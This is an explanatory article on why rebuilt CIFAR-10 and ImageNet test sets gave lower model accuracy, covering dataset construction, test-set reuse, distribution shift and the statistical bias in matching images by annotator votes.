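# Why standardised data collection does not make machine-learning models behave consistently

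## How a dataset is built and what a test score assumes

A machine-learning model is a program that learns a task from examples. For image recognition, the examples are photographs with labels such as "whippet" or "fire truck". The program adjusts itself to one collection of examples, the training set. Developers then measure its accuracy, which is the share of correct labels it gives on a test set of examples it has not seen. The practice of publishing training data and scoring everyone on held-back data goes back to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, adopted it to find out whether the projects it funded were making progress (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*). It has since spread to fields as different as meteorology and sociology.

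A dataset's recipe is the full written procedure for building it, including the source, search terms, filtering, labelling and sampling. Two teams using the same recipe can produce test sets that are not interchangeable. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the test set for ImageNet, the best-known image dataset, and found that models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version. Much of the dispute over that result concerns what a recipe leaves open and an assumption behind every test score.

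### One photograph's way into ImageNet

ImageNet is a database of about 14 million images covering almost 22,000 concepts. People usually use the name for a smaller dataset, from the 2012 edition of a yearly competition. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that the two differ significantly. The competition dataset has 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so most researchers report scores on the validation images, which serve as the test set in practice.

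Suppose someone posts a photo of a whippet on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the photo could end up in the challenge's dataset.

ImageNet's builders began by searching for images online. They took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, and used each class's synonyms as search terms. To get more pictures, they added a word from the parent class, as in "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. A second team that ran the same searches would get different results, because a search engine typically returns a few hundred to a thousand images per query, and which ones it returns depends on what people have uploaded by that date and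 how the site ranks them. Recht and colleagues sorted Flickr results by upload date instead of "relevance" because the relevance ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet itself.

The whippet photo is now in a pool of candidate images, most of them wrong. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) reports that image search was only about 10% accurate, so people had to check the results. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, were shown a grid of candidates with a definition of "whippet" and a link to Wikipedia. They selected every picture that contained a whippet, even if the scene was cluttered or something partly hid the dog.

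The dataset's builders varied the number of workers who had to agree by class, because ordinary people recognise a cat more reliably than a Burmese cat. For each class, at least ten workers voted on an initial random sample. An algorithm used those votes to estimate how far a given level of agreement could be trusted, and workers kept voting on the remaining images until they reached a set level of confidence. The builders published the instructions to workers and the general idea of the algorithm but not the thresholds, and Recht and colleagues found the description of the algorithm too imprecise to rerun it. The original workforce is harder still to reproduce, because it included more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries, and nobody in 2018 could hire the Mechanical Turk population of 2010 to 2012. Even the original thresholds might have meant something different when applied to other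 people's votes.

By this stage the photograph already has its label, which no person chose. It is the class whose name was entered into the search engine. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, stress that workers only confirmed or rejected this label, without knowing the other classes. If a search for whippets returns another slender greyhound, a worker who is not a dog expert will probably accept it, and the error enters the dataset.

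The reported quality of the labels is easy to misread. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. Tsipras and colleagues re-annotated 10,000 validation images and found that more than a fifth contained objects from at least two classes. Both findings can be true because a label can correctly name an object in the image while another label fits just as well.

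In the last step, the builders produce the final sample by splitting the newly collected images at random into validation and test sets. A written protocol can specify a random split completely, but reviewing the images is harder to specify. When Recht and colleagues reviewed their own new set, about half the pictures for "great white shark" showed museum models or statues. The original set had fewer of these, so they replaced some with pictures of other sharks. That was reasonable, but a different team might well have decided differently.

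### Test error and population error

Statisticians describe a source of examples by its distribution, meaning the probabilities with which it produces different kinds of example. For whippets on Flickr these would include how often the dog is running, how often it wears a coat and how often the picture is blurred. Nobody can write such a distribution down, but it can have a name, $D$. Let $f$ be a model, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. The population error is the probability that the model is wrong on a fresh example from $D$:

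$$L_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x) \neq y\,]$$

This is the number that people care about, and no one can observe it. What they can observe is the test error, the share of mistakes on a test set $S$ of $n$ examples:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,f(x_i) \neq y_i\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer. Accuracy is one minus the error.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify treating the second number as an estimate of the first. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. The middle condition is the hardest to meet, and future cases must meet it too if the score is used as a forecast. "Independent" means that the presence of one example does not change the odds of another. Recht and colleagues found a violation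 of this, a batch of near-identical photographs from one Olympic gymnastics final. "One distribution" means that the odds stay the same for every draw, including the cases the model meets in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that no one can test this assumption directly.

The formula for this estimate works for any fixed model, wherever its training data came from. This matters for ImageNet, whose training images came from several search engines and whose validation images came almost entirely from Flickr.

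If the conditions hold, the remaining uncertainty is sampling error, the difference between test score and population score that is due to chance alone. It is easy to calculate. For a model with true accuracy $a$, scores on different test sets of size $n$ scatter around $a$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations. The scatter is widest at $a = 0.5$. With 10,000 images that gives

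$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 1.96 \times 0.005 \approx 0.0098,$$

or about one percentage point either way. At 90% accuracy the interval narrows to about 0.6 points either way. Recht and colleagues, who used an exact method in place of this approximation, also arrived at one point at most, and at no more than two points for a confidence level of 99.99%. A double-digit drop is far outside what chance could produce.

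The same distinction now matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate "benchmark accuracy", performance on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all the similar questions that the set could have included. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* explains that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for which questions happened to be chosen. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions.

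### Splitting a change in score into three parts

Now suppose that a team builds a second test set, $S'$, by following the old recipe, and that the new set comes from a distribution $D'$ which may or may not equal $D$. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two test errors into three terms. With the signs arranged so that a rise in error is positive, their identity reads

$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_D - L_S)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_D)}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{D'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

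The adaptivity gap comes from reuse. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, tells it as a story about a developer. On Monday, say, she tests her first model on untouched data and gets an honest estimate. On Tuesday she has a better idea and wants to test a second model, but she has already seen Monday's result, and the data are no longer independent of what she builds. Over years, a whole field that keeps whatever scores well on one test set may end up with models that suit those particular images. (Strictly, the first term also contains the luck of the old draw. With 50,000 validation images that luck is worth less than half a point.)

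The distribution gap is the change in error caused by a systematic difference between the old and new sources. If the new workers were more willing to accept blurred images of whippets, the resulting change in error would be part of this gap.

An invented example shows how the terms add up.

| Quantity | Error | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Old test set, $L_S$ | 20.0% | yes |
| Old distribution, $L_D$ | 21.0% | no |
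| New distribution, $L_{D'}$ | 29.0% | no |
| New test set, $L_{S'}$ | 28.5% | yes |

The error rises by 8.5 points, from 20.0 to 28.5. Reuse of the old test set had lowered the model's measured error by 1.0 point (the adaptivity gap), the new images are harder for it and add 8.0 (the distribution gap), and chance in sampling those images subtracts 0.5. But the team sees only the two error rates. An adaptivity gap of 8 points and a distribution gap of 1 would produce the same rates, so a single model's scores cannot distinguish the two explanations.

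A larger test set predictably reduces only one of the three terms, sampling error. This error falls with the square root of $n$, so four times as many images would halve it, and a million images would bring it down to about a tenth of a point. The distribution gap does not depend on $n$. In the example, a million new images would measure the 8 points very precisely but would not reduce them. Collecting more images can even widen the gap. Recht and colleagues stopped at 10,000 partly because a bigger set would have meant searching a longer span of years, which might have moved the new distribution further from the old.

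*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the theory for $k$ models tested on the same $n$ examples. If the developers chose all the models without looking at the test set, the scores are off by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If they chose models based on earlier test scores, which is called adaptivity, even a simple strategy can produce a bias as large as $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 100 models and 10,000 images, ignoring constants, the error is roughly 2 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second. The bias shrinks as $n$ grows, but its actual size depends on how people used the test set, and nobody keeps a full record of that. So in theory, reuse could account for a ten-point drop, which is why it was a serious possible explanation when the rebuilt test came out.

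### Three meanings of "standardised"

People call data collection standardised when they mean quite different things, and the differences decide which of these gaps can open up.

Standardised data collection may mean that everyone followed the same written protocol. In metrology, the science of measurement, a reproducibility condition means repeating a measurement at different locations, with different operators and measuring systems. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, says a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not, as far as is practical. Dataset papers rarely give that much detail, as the missing ImageNet thresholds show.

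Standardised collection may also mean using the same equipment and staff. JCGM's matching term, *repeatability condition of measurement*, requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeated measurements within a short time. This is much stricter than following a shared document, because it also holds constant the things nobody thought to write down.

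The training and test sets can also be random draws from one pool, which is collected once, shuffled and split. Only this procedure guarantees that both sets come from the same distribution, however odd the collection was. Recht and colleagues tried it on ImageNet. They divided 250,000 training images at random into five lots of 50,000. For each lot, they trained a standard network, ResNet-50, without those images and then tested it on them, counting an answer as right if the label was among the network's five best guesses. The five accuracies ranged from 92.55% to 92.62%, compared with 92.5% on the original validation set and 84.7% on the rebuilt test set. The agreement among the five lots is good evidence that the network behaves consistently on that pool, but it is no evidence about images from outside the pool.

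Different combinations of these conditions hold in different cases. The rebuilt ImageNet test followed the original's written protocol as closely as its builders could manage, but it used different workers, was made later and did not share a common pool with the original. Hospitals that agree on a scanning protocol may still have different scanners. A laboratory that repeats a cell experiment can keep the same protocol, machines and staff and still be comparing cells grown in different weeks.

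## Rebuilding the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set first and ImageNet's second. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. Training on it takes little computing power, so many researchers had tuned models on it for almost ten years. That made it a good place to check whether reusing one test set does damage. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) reported that a broad range of models lost 4 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on new images.

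That result could have been peculiar to CIFAR-10. Its images are only 32 pixels wide and fall into ten classes, which may be too little variety for models to learn anything dependable. The team therefore repeated the experiment on ImageNet, which has about 24 times as many training images and roughly 100 times as many pixels in each. The 2019 study covers both datasets.

### Two thousand new CIFAR-10 images

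CIFAR-10, published in 2009, contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The pictures came from Tiny Images, an archive of 80 million small photographs collected by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Researchers paid students to pick out usable pictures for each class, then checked the students' choices and removed near-duplicates.

CIFAR-10 was easier to replicate than ImageNet because its source, the Tiny Images archive, still held plenty of unused pictures under the same nouns. Every CIFAR-10 image also has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so Recht and colleagues could look up the keyword it came from. The new set needed a similar mix of keywords to be the same test, because images within a class can look very different. The most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and a stealth bomber looks little like an airliner. Fire trucks are mostly red,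 while other trucks are not. The team took the 25 most common keywords in each class, which together cover more than 95% of the dataset, and matched their shares closely. Stealth bombers, for example, make up 0.92% of the original set and 0.94% of the new one.

Two of the authors then split the work as the original team had. One acted as the student annotators, following the 2009 instruction sheet and looking through the existing CIFAR-10 pictures for each keyword before choosing new ones. The other acted as the researchers and removed pictures that seemed unclear or broke the instructions. From about 9,000 candidates they drew a random sample that kept the keyword proportions, and removed any image that closely resembled one already in CIFAR-10. They ran no model on the new images until the set was complete, so no model could influence the selection.

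The resulting test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images. For a model with 90% accuracy, that size gives a 95% confidence interval from 88.6% to 91.3%, which was precise enough because the team cared only about differences well above one percentage point. They also avoided a larger set because some keywords had few good images left, and adding more doubtful ones would have made the test set unintentionally harder. This was hardly a problem at 2,000 images, since "alley cat" was the only keyword for which the annotator had to go through every available image.

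### Ten thousand new ImageNet images

For ImageNet, the team rebuilt the validation set. Researchers also tune their models on the original validation images, so any harm from reuse should show up there.

The team had no archive of leftover candidates, so they had to go back to Flickr. They searched for photographs taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012 and 11 July 2013, the year right after the final release of the 2012 competition data. They avoided the original years because ImageNet's builders might already have used up the good pictures, and because near-copies of old test images would have been hard to catch. The drawback was that what people photograph could have changed since then. For classes that came up short, they added a second year and widened the search terms much as ImageNet's builders had. They collected 208,145 candidates for a test set of 10,000 images. That is enough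 images to keep sampling error small, and because the test set is less than 1% of the size of the original dataset, there is also less risk of being left with the difficult pictures.

The labelling task on Mechanical Turk stayed close to the original, with 48 candidate images per grid and nearly the same instructions, including the rule against drawings and paintings. One difference was that the new grid did not fit on one screen, so workers had to scroll but could see more detail in each picture.

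At least ten workers judged each image. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of those workers who selected it for its class. If eight of ten workers select a photo shown under the heading "whippet", its selection frequency is 0.8. The number depends on the class as well as the picture. Images of African elephants mostly score between 0.8 and 1.0, while images in the class "nail", meaning the metal fastener, score much lower because many workers took the word to mean fingernails.

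The team used selection frequency to make up for the missing agreement thresholds. They had included at least six images from the original validation set in every grid to measure how often workers in 2018 selected them. They had also resized the new images to the most common size of the old ones, so that the old ones were not easy to spot. For each class, they sorted these old images into five bins by selection frequency, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1.0, and then drew ten new images in the same proportions. If half the old whippets were in the top bin, for example, five of the ten new whippets came from the top bin too. When a bin ran out, they took an image from the next higher one, which affected 0.8% of the set. The new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old ones. The team named this set MatchedFrequency, and it is the main version of ImageNetV2.

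They then reviewed every picture by hand and replaced wrong or near-duplicate ones, repeating this for 33 rounds until the set stopped changing. This hand-picking could have made the test harder, so they saved the set from each round and later scored a standard network on all of them. The reviewing raised the network's accuracy by about 4 points, so the drop would have been larger without it.

### Lower scores in nearly the same order

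The team tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet. Most were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. A few used older techniques, such as random features and Fisher vectors. All 101 models scored lower on the new images.

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1, 1 |
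| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16, 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23, 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 30, 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (32k) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 34, 34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4, 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
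| ImageNet | MobileNet v1 | 71.0% | 57.4% | 13.6 | 54, 56 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64, 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues give a range of 11 to 14 points. That range roughly fits the convolutional networks, although the best of them lost only a little over 10 points. The Fisher vector models lost 6 to 11 points, but the weakest of them had scored only 21% on the original test set.

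These figures use top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's first guess. The best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90% in top-5 accuracy, which accepts the right label anywhere among five guesses. The best entries in the ImageNet competition had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014. The best model of 2018 therefore scored about as well on the new images as the best 2013 entry had in its own competition, and the authors describe the loss as roughly five years of progress.

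The order of the models hardly changed on the new test sets. No model moved more than four places among the 34 tested on CIFAR-10, or more than five among the 67 tested on ImageNet. The changes at the top of the ImageNet list mean little, because the four best models all scored between 72.1% and 72.2% on the new set, with an uncertainty of about 0.9 points either way.

If each model is a point on a graph, with old accuracy along the bottom and new accuracy up the side, the points lie close to a straight line. In percentage points, the lines that fit best are

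$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

For a CIFAR-10 model with 90% accuracy on the old test, the line gives 79.4% on the new one, a drop of 10.6 points. For a model with 95%, it gives about 87.9%, a drop of 7.1, so a gain of five points on the old test corresponds to about eight and a half on the new one. On ImageNet the expected drop shrinks much less, from 12.5 points for a model with 70% to 11.4 for one with 80%. Both slopes are clearly above 1, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet.

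"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" interprets these results to mean that more accurate models are also more robust. This is true if robustness means losing fewer percentage points of accuracy. But if it means a smaller relative increase in errors, the best CIFAR-10 model could reasonably be called less robust than the weakest. Its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's not quite doubled, from 16.7% to 32.1%.

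### Whether tuning on the old tests explains the drop

When accuracy on the new test sets is plotted against accuracy on the old ones, the slopes are above 1, and the latest models tend to have the smallest drops. If improvements had come partly from fitting the old test images, the latest models should have had the largest drops, because they had the most rounds of tuning behind them. For example, if half of every improvement on CIFAR-10 had come from fitting its particular 10,000 test images, each point gained on the old test would have brought only half a point on the new one, giving a slope of 0.5. If later improvements had been nothing but fitting, new accuracy would have stopped rising. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* observes that a researcher who cared only about the new test set would have done best to keep improving on the old one.

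Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not rule out every form of overfitting. Reuse might have inflated all the old scores by the same amount, say three points, which would lower the whole line without changing its slope. The slope also reflects both the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap. If better models cope much better with the new images, that could hide an adaptivity gap that grows over time. To settle the question, someone would have needed to split off a random part of the original collection and keep it hidden for years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such set for either dataset, and they recommend that future dataset builders keep one, which they call a "super hold-out".

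Cross-validation comes fairly close to this. The team divided the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other four plus the official test images, then tested it on the part they had left out. A VGG network, a standard design of the time, scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts, compared with 93.6% on the official test set and 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1. Two stronger networks also did slightly better on the left-out parts than on the official test set. Researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the official test images, but not by their scores on these parts. If that had inflated the official scores by several points, scores on the left-out parts should have been several points lower. Results on five parts of the ImageNet training set were similar. This evidence is imperfect because developers also adjust their models to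 do well on the training images, but it weighs against a large constant inflation more than the paper's own discussion suggests.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured part of the effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They deliberately used the test set to choose hyperparameters, which textbooks forbid. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training. They pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, split them at random, and trained a network with each of 30 random combinations of settings. They then chose the best combination in two ways, once by accuracy on a separate validation set and once by accuracy on the test set. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight network designs.

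Choosing settings on the test set raised average reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points across the eight designs and did not change their ranking. In 48% of the runs, both methods picked the same settings, so there was no gain. The advantage also disappeared when Fregonara and colleagues tested the selected models on CIFAR-10.1. The inflation is nearly the same for every design, so it would not show up in a slope, but it is tiny. One of the eight, a VGG network, had lost 8.1 points in the 2019 study, and choosing its settings on the test set raised its reported accuracy by only 0.13 points.

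That figure covers a single random search. Fregonara and colleagues say that their method does not capture the effect that builds up when hundreds of groups adjust their designs to each other's published scores. The low number therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of a decade of reuse, but it does show that the most obvious kind of misuse distorts results very little on a test set of this size.

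The theory allows much more overfitting than occurred, and Recht and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that research communities may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder, an algorithm that protects competition leaderboards by restricting how entrants interact with the test set. The second is that the models people train may be too similar for selection among them to exploit the quirks of one test set. The team found that convolutional networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10, but thought their data gave little reason to prefer either explanation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* later argued for the second, and describes the overfitting in the two rebuilt tests as "limited to non-existent".

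### Other explanations the team tried

Several more ordinary causes could have produced the drop on CIFAR-10, and the appendices go through them. The original test set turned out to contain about 800 images, 8% of the total, that closely resemble training images. Models get almost all of these right, and CIFAR-10.1 has none. For a model with 93% accuracy overall and 100% on the near-duplicates, the accuracy $a$ on the remaining images follows from

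$$0.93 = 0.92\,a + 0.08 \times 1.00,$$

which gives $a \approx 0.924$. Near-duplicates therefore account for 0.6 points of a drop of 8 or more.

The original settings may have suited the old test set better than the new one, so the team retrained a VGG network over a grid of learning rates and two other settings. The best combination raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 from 85.3% to 85.8%. The class proportions were also slightly off, with ships making up 8% of the new images and 10% of the original ones. An exactly balanced version raised the scores of weaker models by about 0.3 points but did not improve the best model's score.

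They also added about 1,000 of the new images to the training data and tested on the rest. If the new images differed in some learnable way, this should have raised accuracy. Accuracy went from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in the other, and both gains are within chance. They took this as evidence that either the two sets do not differ much or the network could not learn the difference. But the experiment was not a strong test, because the added images made up only about 2% of the enlarged training set.

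The researchers also trained networks to tell old test images from new ones. The best was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It learned from only 3,200 examples, and a larger sample might have revealed a clearer difference. Whatever separates the two sets is not obvious, yet it lowers the accuracy of typical networks by about 8 points.

### Three ImageNet tests from one pool

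For ImageNet, the team built two more test sets of ten images per class from the same Flickr candidates and workers' votes, changing only how they selected the images. For Threshold0.7, they drew at random from the images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For TopImages, they took the ten images in each class with the highest selection frequency. They reviewed both sets by hand to remove mislabelled images, as they had done for MatchedFrequency.

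| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change, top-1 | Average change, top-5 | ResNet-152, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | | | 78.3% |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points | 67.0% |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points | 75.3% |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points | 80.3% |

The choice of sampling rule, which the original papers did not fully document, changes accuracy about as much as years of work on network design did. Average top-1 accuracy differs by 14 points between MatchedFrequency and TopImages. Excluding AlexNet and two small networks of similar accuracy, the convolutional networks in the study differ by up to the same amount on the original test, from 69.0% for VGG-11 to 82.9% for PNASNet-large. In top-5 accuracy, the sampling rule makes a difference of about 10 points and the choice of network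 about 8.

All three rules are defensible. Threshold0.7 in particular looks like an ordinary quality filter. A team that had built only that version would have found a drop of about 3 points and might not have published it. A team that had built only TopImages would have found that models do better on the new data than on the original test set.

TopImages also provides evidence against overfitting, because nobody had tuned a model on its images and the convolutional networks still scored higher on them than on the original test images. The one faint hint of overfitting is in top-5 accuracy, where the line for TopImages has a slope of 0.88, the only slope in the study clearly below 1. Recht and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to overfitting or to scores approaching the 100% limit.

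Images that fewer workers select are harder for models even though their labels are correct. Average accuracy on MatchedFrequency images with a selection frequency between 0.4 and 0.6 was about 20 points lower than on the whole set. The authors point out that they could have built an even harder test from correctly labelled Flickr pictures that most workers selected.

Selection frequency doesn't fully explain the drop. The original validation set has the lowest average selection frequency of the four, 0.71, which should make it the hardest, but models scored much higher on it than on MatchedFrequency. When old and new images with similar selection frequencies are compared, accuracy is still lower on the new ones, by 5 to 10 points in the highest and lowest bins and by about 20 in the middle ones. Either the new images were harder in some way not reflected in the votes, or the votes were a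 poor way to match the two sets.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concludes that the distribution gap is the leading explanation for the drop in accuracy, and that the gap probably comes from small variations in how people label and select images. The researchers had matched the source, the instructions and the task format, but still found it "astonishingly hard" to reproduce the original distributions. The paper also attributes the drop partly to the models, which it says fail to generalise to slightly harder images even under favourable conditions. It does not treat the result as a fault in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For future datasets, it recommends publishing the code along with the images and having all annotators label a common set of images, so that others can compare workforces.

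### Newer models on the same images

In the 2019 study, the best model made 160 mistakes on the 10,000 images in the original CIFAR-10 test set. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy, or about 40 mistakes, for a large general-purpose vision model with only a simple classifier trained on top. The best models now make so few mistakes on the original test that it can hardly distinguish them.

ImageNetV2 remains in use, and models still score lower on it than on the original validation set. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent image models without training them on ImageNet's labelled examples. Instead, the models matched each picture to the written names of the classes. PE-Core-L scored 83.6% on the original validation set and 77.9% on ImageNetV2, SigLIP2 scored 83.8% and 77.8%, and the paper's own model, IronViT-Softmax, scored 83.3% and 76.9%.

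In 2019, PNASNet-large scored 82.9% on the original images, almost the same as PE-Core-L, but only 72.2% on the new ones. If the 2026 figures refer to MatchedFrequency, as is usual, the drop has shrunk from nearly 11 points to about 6. The 2019 line would have predicted 72.6% for PE-Core-L, more than 5 points below its actual score, so the line does not hold for every kind of model. One plausible reason is that models like PE-Core-L did not learn the task from ImageNet's own training set, so they have less of an advantage on pictures from the original collection. They also trained on far larger and more varied data, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

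## Why accuracy fell on the rebuilt ImageNet test

Recht and colleagues attributed the average drop of almost 12 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test to slightly harder images, but they could not say what made them harder. Other researchers have since offered two less worrying explanations. One is that the team matched the images using too few votes and so picked harder ones by accident. The other is that many images have more than one correct label, while the usual scoring accepts only one. Both explanations are hard to reconcile with the finding that trained people do equally well on the old and new images.

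### How ten votes can mislead

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue that matching new images to old ones by selection frequency, as Recht's team did, made the new test harder. They compare this matching to repeating a drug trial for an age-linked disease, where the new patients must be about the same ages as the original ones for the results to be comparable.

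An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. Nobody can observe that share, so Recht and colleagues estimated it from about ten votes per image. An image that 60% of workers would select will still get eight or more votes out of ten about one time in six.

Errors like this don't cancel out, even though they go up as often as down. Engstrom and colleagues use coins to show why. Pile A holds rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B holds fair ones. A researcher who wants coins from pile B that match pile A flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time. About one in 1,024 fair coins will pass. Their records match those of the rigged coins, but in ten more flips they would average five heads. She can't detect the mistake from the first ten flips, because she used them to choose the coins.

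Many of the Flickr candidates were poor examples of their class, while the original test images had already passed ImageNet's own screening. If a candidate and an old image both got eight votes out of ten, the candidate's score was more likely to be too high by chance. This could explain why models did worse on new images than on old ones with the same measured selection frequency.

### The size of the bias in a simple model

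Engstrom and colleagues make the argument exact with a simplified model. They describe the true selection frequencies $s$ in the raw pool with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and whose mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The original test images get a similar curve that leans towards higher values:

$$p_{\text{pool}}(s) = \text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta), \qquad p_{\text{old}}(s) = \text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$$

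Each candidate image gets $k$ votes from $n$ workers. To match the old images, the team keeps candidates with $k$ votes at a rate proportional to how much more common that count is among old images than in the pool. For these two curves, the ratio is proportional to

$$\frac{k+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta}.$$

A candidate with true frequency $s$ gets $ns$ votes on average, so its chance of selection is proportional to $(ns+\alpha)/(n+\alpha+\beta)$. If the team knew $s$ exactly, the chance would be proportional to $s$ alone. The extra $\alpha$ gives every candidate some chance of getting in, however few workers would really select it. Multiplying this chance by the pool's curve and rescaling gives the rebuilt set:

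$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}(s)$$

The rebuilt set is therefore a mixture of the distribution the team wanted and the raw pool it was trying to filter. Take $\alpha = \beta = 2$. The pool then has a mean of 0.5 and the old images a mean of 0.6. With ten annotators, the rebuilt set is 10/14 target and 4/14 raw pool, so its mean is

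$$\frac{10}{14}\times 0.6 + \frac{4}{14}\times 0.5 \approx 0.571.$$

| Annotators per image | Share from the target | Share from the raw pool | True mean of the rebuilt set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5/9 | 4/9 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 10/14 | 4/14 | 0.571 |
| 40 | 40/44 | 4/44 | 0.591 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

In every row, the votes used for the matching would average 0.6, as intended. Increasing the number of annotators from 10 to 40 cuts the shortfall from 0.029 to 0.009, but no finite number removes it. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are only illustrative, and the real pool had a more complicated distribution.

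### Forty new votes per image

To test whether this had happened to ImageNetV2, Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes for each of its images and for part of the original validation set. Each grid of 48 pictures mixed ten old images, ten new ones, 22 other Flickr candidates and six controls from other classes, and workers had no way of knowing which was which. These votes gave a fair measure because they had not been used to choose the images. Workers selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time. In the 2019 votes, workers had selected the new images slightly more often, at 73% against 71%.

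Both figures are much higher than in 2019. Engstrom and colleagues think this is because they took more care over the quality of the votes. They paid workers roughly twice as much, shuffled the order of the pictures and accepted only workers who had at least 95% of their past tasks approved. The approval rule can make a large difference. In an earlier study they cite, 16.4% of workers without such an approval record said they had had a fatal heart attack, compared with 0.4% of those with one.

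A new workforce might also have treated the old and new images differently, so the team reanalysed the 2019 votes. If noise in the votes contributed to the accuracy gap, using fewer votes should widen it. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the gap grew from about 12 points to 14. They also used five of each image's votes to choose images and the remaining votes to measure them. The chosen images averaged 0.71 on the votes used to select them and 0.69 on the others.

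In a further test, they removed candidates that fewer than two of four separate workers had selected, then ran the same matching on the rest. The resulting set had nearly the same measured selection frequency as one drawn from the full pool, but models scored about 3 points higher on it. If the matching worked properly, the starting pool shouldn't have affected accuracy. These checks are strong evidence that the bias exists in the original data, although ten votes per image are too few to measure its full effect on accuracy.

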